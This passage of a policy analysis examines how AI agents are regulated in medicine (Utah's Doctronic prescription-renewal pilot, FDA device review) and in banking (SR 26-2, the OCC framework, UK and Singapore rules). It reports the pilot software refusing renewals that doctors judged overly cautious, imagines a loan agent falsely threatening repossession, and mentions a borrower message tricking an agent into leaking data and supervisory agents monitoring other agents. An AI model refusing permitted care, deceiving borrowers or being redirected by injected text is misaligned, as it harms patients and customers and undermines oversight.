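### The second permission: authority to prescribe

FDA authorisation would not by itself let an agent prescribe. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and the states decide who that is. They license doctors and, within limits, professionals such as nurse practitioners.

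Utah used its regulatory sandbox to get around its own licensing law. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox and can vary a state rule for a single product, but only temporarily and under supervision, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's professional licensing division is also a party to the Doctronic agreement, but the medical licensing board, whose members include practising doctors, is not (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

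In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that a state cannot waive federal law. Discussing a newer Utah pilot, she asked whether the product was a medical device, whether it had needed FDA permission before the pilot began, and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all. The FDA's signal that it would not intervene against Doctronic does not answer these questions, and it protects the company only as long as the agency keeps to it.

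The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if both the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Senator Ted Cruz's broader SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would give AI developers waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Such a waiver may not be enough for an agent that prescribes, because the requirement for a licensed practitioner is in a statute rather than a regulation.

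Two advocacy groups have drafted bills for states to copy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would set up an advisory board on autonomous clinical practice within a state's licensing division. The bill excludes software that only advises a provider who remains responsible for the decision, much as the federal exemption does. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, starts from the premise that clinicians and patients will use AI whatever legislators do, and that restrictive laws push patients towards unregulated consumer tools.

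### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. In a study the company published in July 2025, its system matched human clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care video consultations and their treatment plans in 99%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the state. They were weak evidence for this use, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

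The pilot covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals for about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, mentions treatments for hypertension, diabetes and depression among them. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the drug list for the state had several more drugs removed before the launch.

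The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's system confirms the patient's identity and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds a problem, it transfers the patient to a doctor at the company's telehealth service. The database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't contain the notes and test results a doctor would have. If the patient's kidneys are failing or a hospital stopped the drug last month, the system gets that information only if the patient mentions it.

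A doctor has to approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. For the next phase, Nonalgorithmic describes a later check of the next 1,000, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report a sample of about 10%. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce. Doctors had authorised the renewals that the software recommended, so the early results come from a human-in-the-loop system and not yet from an autonomous agent.

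Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy of its kind for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But Doctronic's terms of service included a clause denying any liability for malpractice. In May, Utah's AI office proposed deleting that clause.

### What the early results measure

Over the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of the cases that doctors reviewed. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second doctor. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it. Out of every 100 requests, the first doctor accepted about 66 renewals, the second accepted another 4, and neither accepted 2. The system declined to renew the other 28, and the doctors considered about 9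 of those refusals overly cautious.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second one, so the second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement. The doctors were also Doctronic's own, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about fainting, the doctor reading the summary might not have thought of it either. The state has since started an independent review. Agreement between doctors and software doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off.

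After about three months, Utah's AI office reported no serious safety incidents. It also relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated every disagreement between the system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

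Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce that the company could respond to the overly cautious refusals by tuning the system to approve more renewals. This would make it more useful, since a patient who needlessly has to see a doctor gains little from an automated service. But some of the new approvals would be harder cases, and the 91% agreement on the earlier approvals would be little evidence of how well the system handles them.

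### The doctors' objections and the state's answer

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed the 20 April request to halt the pilot, although some accounts date it to March. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) followed a day later. According to News From The States, the state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The state said it could change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks were missed. State officials and the board have since formed a joint working group.

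Pharmacists had a more specific objection. One commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but a pharmacist can.

The state's May memorandum dealt mainly with missing medical records. The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a video appointment first. It decided this would exclude too many people, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who declined why. The office noted that pharmacists in most states may already issue emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone.

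The office conceded that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and a long medical history matters most in chronic illness. Two of its other arguments are weaker than it acknowledged. It relied partly on a doctor reviewing every renewal, but doctors will not do that in later phases. It also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but the same memorandum proposed requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. A committee had checked the list before launch, but the board's members and pharmacists still found drugs on it that worried them.

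Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford Law School, considers most of the drugs low risk but has warned that such programmes could grow in scope. Utah soon let a second company, Legion Health, renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In September 2026 the state let Nolla Health's software issue first prescriptions, for acne treatments that adults apply to their skin. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the software issues them, and checks those for the next 500 daily afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The software can choose only from approved treatments, and Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The software also analyses photographs of the face, so it fails the first criterion of the decision-support exemption.

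Utah has changed how it runs these pilots. Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch, and the new pilots announced in October include outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

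### How the FDA reviews a device

If a company does go to the FDA, the route depends mostly on risk and on whether a similar device already exists. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class II devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no such equivalent, so its manufacturer can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency also sets conditions for that type of device, and later manufacturers can use the first device as their comparison in a 510(k). Class III devices generally need full premarket approval.

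In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first device it authorised to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

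The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Experts at an independent reading centre used more detailed images to establish who had more than mild retinopathy. Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had it, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity (the share of sick people a test detects) of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The company had agreed targets with the FDA in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

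These figures imply that IDx-DR missed 25 people who needed a referral and sent 65 to a specialist unnecessarily. These errors were acceptable partly because many people with diabetes were not having their eyes examined at all. Anyone the software missed would also have another test a year later, and a specialist would examine anyone it referred before treating them. EyeArt, which does a similar job, received 510(k) clearance in 2020 based on a comparison with IDx-DR.

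An agent that renews prescriptions would be harder to test this way. IDx-DR diagnoses a single condition, and experts with better images can check the result. No image can show whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant, and competent doctors may disagree. IDx-DR is also autonomous only in making the diagnosis, and a person carries out whatever follows.

The FDA has cleared at least one device built on a large language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that a product from UpDoc received a 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The model holds the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the clinical decision. MedTech Dive later wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be true if UpDoc had clearance but was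 not yet selling the product.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

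The paper proposes rating each function of a device on two axes. One is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is the software's activity, which has four levels that Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) names. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the renewal agent.

| Level of activity | What the software does | The renewal agent at this level |
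|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information, such as a risk score | Tells the patient when the tablets will run out |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells someone what to do | Tells the patient to see a doctor about dizziness |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health professional's supervision | Prepares a renewal for a doctor to approve |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts by itself | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy |

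The FDA would judge the level by what the software does, not how it is labelled. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. A conversation can move up a level as it goes on, so the agency is considering tests of whole conversations. It might treat software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The FDA also counts unnecessary alarm as a harm, so software cannot score well by sending everyone to the emergency department.

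Higher activity does not always mean higher overall risk. In the FDA's example, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when both have similar supervision.

### Testing software as one would examine a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before release, modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first benchmark the finished device, in the form users will receive, on whichever of ten elements suit its purpose. Innolitics lists the elements in four groups. The tests for the renewal agent are invented.

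| Group | What the benchmarks cover | A possible test for the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty | A patient mentions black stools while renewing a blood thinner |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | The patient names a new painkiller that interacts with the drug |
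| Generalisability | Consistency across wordings and repeated runs, performance across groups of patients | The same patient answers in broken English |
| Agentic competence | Planning, noticing when a tool fails, stopping for a human before irreversible steps | The pharmacy database returns another patient's record |

Benchmarks can be misleading if the questions were in the model's training data or are so easy that every product passes. The manufacturer would therefore also confirm performance in clinical settings, in one of five ways: running the device on old cases, running it alongside live care with its output hidden, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or carrying out a prospective study. The last two would expose patients to more risk, and the FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

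For questions with several acceptable answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". Under its proposed benchmarking principles, judges, including language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that supplies the model. Utah's early figures would not meet that standard because Doctronic's own doctors did the judging.

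The comparison with medical training is imperfect because exams are weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a doctor. A person who knows the right treatment for a hundred conditions probably has a general understanding of medicine. But a language model can answer the same questions correctly and still fail in ways that would be strange in a doctor, for example when a patient rewords a symptom. The FDA's consistency tests directly address such failures, but nobody yet knows how many variations would be enough.

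### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real cases and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this exchange and said it would file a comment before the 19 October deadline. It argues that a study before release measures one version of the software, frozen months earlier, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. It openly acknowledges that the exchange is commercially attractive because companies would pay for more of the evidence after they start earning money.

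The argument holds for software whose mistakes show up quickly. If Nolla's acne cream irritates the skin, the patient will notice within days and stop using it. But a wrongly renewed diuretic may upset a patient's salt levels for weeks, and the hospital that treats her may never connect the problem with the renewal. Monitoring would miss that harm unless someone followed up with patients.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange. She notes that its existing guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA doesn't explain how manufacturers should specify what a device with such variable outputs ought to do, which they must do before they can set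 a pass mark.

### Foundation models and agents

A company that builds a renewal agent on another company's foundation model may know little about how that model was trained. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model's training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with permission, but they would still have to prove their own product was safe. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to take part. It also asks how manufacturers should detect a supplier's changes to its model, and raises pre-agreed change plans as one way to handle expected updates.

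The FDA asked whether agents need extra testing or oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to review the work, but it proposed no separate rules for them. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, or how the two axes relate to Classes I to III. Formal guidance could take years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came after that.

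A federal research programme may give the FDA an actual case to decide before then. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, has launched ADVOCATE to develop AI agents for cardiovascular disease. The programme aims to obtain FDA authorisation for an agent that helps manage patients' care around the clock, and to develop a second agent that supervises the first. The FDA's paper includes a question about these "machine-based supervisory agents". A supervisory agent could review far more cases than doctors can, but it may well make the same mistakes as the first agent if both are built on the same foundation model. ADVOCATE's agent would face harder decisions than Doctronic's if it adjusted treatment for heart failure, where the right dose can change from week to week.

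### Where the renewal agent falls on the two axes

In Utah's first phase, the renewal agent would be a supervised, action-taking function, and it would become fully autonomous once it sent renewals without a doctor's approval. Its position on the other axis depends on the drug. An unneeded extra month of a cholesterol drug, or a month without it, rarely does much harm. Apixaban can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient, but refusing to renew it is not automatically safe either, because a patient who needs it and runs out may have a stroke.

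The agent therefore has no single position on the FDA's grid, and a company would do better to seek permission for groups of drugs with similar risks. Utah's phases partly group drugs this way, but they require the same 250 approvals for every class. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. That might be acceptable for cholesterol drugs but is hard to accept for anticoagulants. If Nolla's first 100 patients had no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which matters less for a mild acne cream.

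### Europe and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. If more than one class applies, the strictest one counts, so an agent that renews prescriptions might be in Class III because it covers a few anticoagulants, and move to a lower class if its maker removed them.

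The wording of Rule 11 fits advisory software better than agents. An agent that sends a prescription renewal does more than provide information for a decision, so a literal reading could place it under "all other software" in Class I, which has the lightest requirements. Treating software more lightly because it acts alone would make little sense, and regulators are unlikely to read the rule that way, but the text could be clearer. The European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including Rule 11, in December 2025. EU approval of an agent as a device would not give it authority to prescribe. The EU's directive on cross-border healthcare defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

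The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024, with a very different purpose from Utah's. Companies and regulators use it to study problems that existing rules handle badly, such as false statements in AI-written summaries and declining performance after release. Taking part neither counts as approval nor exempts a product from the device rules. Regulators can therefore learn how to test an agent without exposing patients to an unapproved one, but they get less evidence than Utah's pilots provide about how agents perform in routine use. A company that wanted to run the renewal agent in Britain would still need a doctor or another qualified prescriber to issue each prescription.

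## Putting an agent to work inside a bank

A US bank does not need permission to use an agent on its own loans. The bank's managers decide whether the agent is safe enough, and government examiners may later ask them how they decided. Federal guidance has long helped banks make such decisions about quantitative models, but since April 2026 it has explicitly excluded agents.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to service its car loans. The agent answers borrowers' messages, moves payment dates, waives late fees and offers borrowers in financial difficulty a few months without payments. It runs on a supplier's foundation model and uses the bank's own statistical model to estimate which borrowers are likely to default. The guidance covers the default model but not the agent that acts on its estimates.

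### How banks check their models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would rise together, and too few people inside the banks challenged those models.

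On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The 2011 definition did not require a model to be complex.

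How carefully a bank should check a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that predicts defaults and is used to price $4 billion of loans is highly material. A model that predicts how many people will phone the call centre probably isn't, so the bank may simply list it and watch for changes that would make it more material.

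Validation checks whether a model performs as expected. It normally happens before first use and has three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the design, the assumptions and the data. They might ask why the loan-default model ignores a borrower's rent. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of 10,000 borrowers would default and 420 did, the bank has 120 more defaults than expected. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 35, so the validators need another explanation, such as a recession or a flaw in the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

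The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy. A vendor may withhold its code and data, but the bank should still learn how the model works, what data the vendor developed it on and how well it performs.

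No bank will face supervisory criticism merely for not following SR 26-2, though examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets the frequency of model reviews vary, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

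### Footnote 3 and the missing request for information

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional machine learning. For anything it does not cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls.

Even without the footnote, the loan-servicing agent would have fitted the definition of a model badly, because it produces messages and account changes, not quantitative estimates. A simpler agent that waived fees according to fixed rules would also be out of scope, because it would not meet that definition.

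On 1 May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether the Fed's guidance on AI was "fit for the future". The OCC said that month that the three agencies would issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. As of early December they do not appear to have done so.

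### Which validation steps fail for an agent

A bank could voluntarily apply the guidance to its agent. Some of the steps would work well, but most of those that rely on numbers would not.

Conceptual soundness is hard to assess because no economic theory connects a borrower's message to the agent's decision to waive a fee. The guidance offers alternatives for models like this, such as interpretability measures and comparison with other models, but these only partly explain why a language model acted as it did. Validators can learn more from the system around the model. They can read the agent's instructions, list the tools it can use and check whether the loan software would reject a six-month payment holiday when the limit is three months. The last check is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

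Outcomes analysis fails more seriously. Banks often back-test a model by running it on old data and comparing its estimates with known results. This works for the default model because its estimates don't change who defaulted, but an agent's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a borrower wrote last March that she had lost her job, an employee offered her two months without payments, and she resumed paying in June. If the agent would have offered smaller instalments instead, the bank doesn't know how she would have replied, so it can't test the agent's second step, or any later one, against real events.

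Even a complete record would not be enough to score the agent, because more than one response, such as a payment holiday or smaller instalments, might be reasonable. The agent could also get a borrower to pay by falsely threatening to take her car next week, which would count as a success if validators looked only at repayments. They therefore have to judge the whole sequence of actions, in which small errors add up. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes only about 90% of cases without a mistake. Repeating a test may also give a different result, so one successful run is weak evidence. The bank can run the agent alongside employees without letting it act, or test it on simulated borrowers, though these may be more patient and coherent than real ones.

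Monitoring still works in principle, but it has to be much faster. A bank might review the model that predicts loan defaults every quarter, because loans take months to go bad. If an agent reviewed on the same schedule takes 4,000 actions a day and gets one in a thousand seriously wrong, it will make about 360 serious errors before the first report, which would show a success rate of 99.9%. The bank therefore needs to detect and stop rare harmful actions quickly, as well as watch for a falling success rate.

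Effective challenge carries over best, since any consequential system benefits from a qualified person who can object to it. That person is hard to find because the people who know most about the foundation model work for its supplier, and the bank's validators may have spent their careers on credit statistics.

The expectations for vendor models depend on the bank being able to study a product and then rely on what it learned. But the supplier of a foundation model may replace it or retire the version the bank tested, leaving the bank with months of evidence about software no longer in use. Banks can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, but small banks have little bargaining power.

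SR 26-2 asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data or methods. This part of the guidance fits agents better than the models it was written for. If the loan-servicing agent and the agent that detects fraud run on the same foundation model, one bad update could affect both. *American Banker*'s column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that agents may also pass work to each other, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but a chain of five agents could have five owners and nobody responsible for the final result.

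### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October. The OCC defines it as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The OCC applies the term even to a simple agent that follows rules, so it does not imply that a system surpasses people.

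The framework has sixteen components in six groups, or "pillars". Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars. For each pillar, the right-hand column below gives an invented question about the loan-servicing agent.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent change an interest rate, or only a payment date? |
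| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a borrower if it wrongly refuses help? |
| Control | Human controls (approval beforehand or live monitoring); cybersecurity; model risk management; privacy; data governance; legal compliance | Can a borrower's message trick it into revealing another customer's balance? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who receives the alert if fee waivers double overnight? |
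| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Could employees handle the messages if the supplier's model were down for two days? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who tested the spending limit, and did that person also build it? |

The component on model risk management partly fills the gap left by footnote 3. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the principles may offer guidance on agents, but a bank may adapt how often and how independently it applies them. Relevant factors include how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice and how much it depends on outside models.

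Nearly everything in the OCC's framework is optional. A bank "may" document what its agent is designed to do and "may" test how to suspend it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the agent misreports a borrower's payments, that is a compliance problem, as it would be if an employee had done it. The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

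### Classifying the loan-servicing agent

The OCC suggests that banks may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency they give the system and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible correction to SR 26-2, under which only the advanced model would resemble what banks validate.

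The OCC calls its risk tiers illustrative. The table below applies the OCC's three criteria to four tasks the bank might give the agent and ranks the tasks against each other.

| Task | Consequence of an error | Agency and oversight | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to borrowers | An employee can correct it before sending | The employee decides | Lowest |
| Moves a payment date by up to ten days | A failed payment or a fee, which the bank can refund | The agent acts, and employees review a sample | Lower middle |
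| Grants or refuses up to three months without payments | A borrower may pay more interest, or default after a wrong refusal | The agent acts, and employees review refusals the next day | Upper middle |
| Orders the repossession of a car | The borrower may lose a job along with the car | The agent acts, and employees can intervene | Highest |

All four tasks could use the same foundation model, so the bank can lower the risk by removing a permission, without improving the model. For example, it could let the agent prepare a repossession file but let only an employee order the repossession. Whether this also lowers the tier should depend on how well the employee checks the file.

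The classification also depends on whether the bank really separates the tasks. If one agent has access to all the tools and only its written instructions prohibit it from ordering repossessions, the bank should put the whole agent in the highest tier. If each task had its own credentials, the bank could justify separate tiers.

A bank that judges each of an agent's actions separately can miss a serious pattern. Wrongly refusing one $25 fee waiver does little harm and is easy to reverse. But if the agent grants waivers less often to people who write in poor English, thousands of these decisions could lead to a discrimination case. An employee who reviews them one at a time is unlikely to notice the problem. The bank should therefore classify fee waivers by their combined effect.

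### How much autonomy banks allow

The best recent evidence on what financial firms let agents do is a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises it. The survey covered 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 completed the full version with detailed questions about agents. The percentages below refer to those 105.

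| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Plan to within 12 months | 14% |
| Use them for decision support | 80% |
| Let them carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Require human approval for certain actions only | 22% |
| Give them broad autonomy | 2% |

The headline figure of 80% overstates how far firms have handed over decisions, because it includes advisory tools that only support decisions. The 46% figure is closer to the share of firms with agents that act. About two firms, or 2%, have agents with broad autonomy.

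No more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The loan-servicing agent would therefore be unusual in Britain if it granted payment holidays by itself. Firms are more willing to let agents communicate with customers. About 16% already let them do so automatically, and the share is 34% when planned uses are included. An agent that only answers questions can still mislead a borrower about her rights, so this growth carries risks even if few firms let agents initiate payments.

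The survey covers only the firms that answered, which classified their own systems, and the regulators did not present it as a full assessment of the sector. Even so, only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, although 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Many firms therefore rely on products that they did not build and may not monitor closely.

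### Three other ways to hold a bank to account

Britain has mostly applied its existing rules to AI in banks. These include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can personally penalise the senior manager responsible for that area if they can show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

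Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager over a technology failure involving a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank checked them properly. A manager responsible for the loan-servicing agent could expect similar questions about a foundation model. The authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, also require larger banks with approved internal models to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The principles define a model to include qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text fits within them more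 easily than within SR 26-2.

Personal liability gives the responsible manager a strong reason to ask difficult questions before launch, but it does not establish how much testing is enough. What counts as "reasonable steps" may become clear only after an enforcement case. Liability may also encourage managers to collect signed documents that protect them, whether or not the agent works.

Singapore has gone further in writing guidance specifically for AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for all financial institutions that expressly covered generative AI and agents. Under the proposals, boards and senior managers would oversee the risks, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Controls would cover the system's whole life, including testing, human oversight, outside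 suppliers and changes. Breaking such guidelines is not itself an offence, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

Singapore's measure of reliance resembles what the OCC calls transfer of agency, but Singapore also measures complexity, which could lead to different results. The rules-based agent in the OCC's example would score low on complexity and high on the other two measures, so a Singaporean bank that averaged the three scores might check it too lightly.

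US states have moved closer to Singapore's approach than the federal agencies have. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026), and concerns financial technology companies as well as banks (PYMNTS, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). By mid-November state regulators were making AI a routine part of supervision and telling firms how they were expected to document its use (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

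The playbook is especially useful to small banks, most of which are below the $30 billion level at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant. But a state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the OCC did not write its framework for either agency. A bank that prepares carefully for the state's questions could still face different ones from a federal examiner.

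### Flexibility or examination without a standard

The case for flexible guidance starts with SR 11-7's poor fit with language models, described above. It was designed for statistical models, and according to *American Banker*'s column, applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed careful projects. A detailed replacement might also become outdated. Rules written in 2023 for chatbots that only answered questions would have been little help to a bank whose agent can reschedule a loan. Stanley (2026) explains in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that AI is changing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, but adds that banks must still face the risks.

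Banks have also been fairly cautious, even without detailed rules. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that in May the OCC supported their "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, in which people still oversee the work and most uses are in productivity and customer service. The British survey suggests similar caution, although its firms answer to different regulators. Banks may become less cautious once a competitor saves a lot of money with an autonomous agent.

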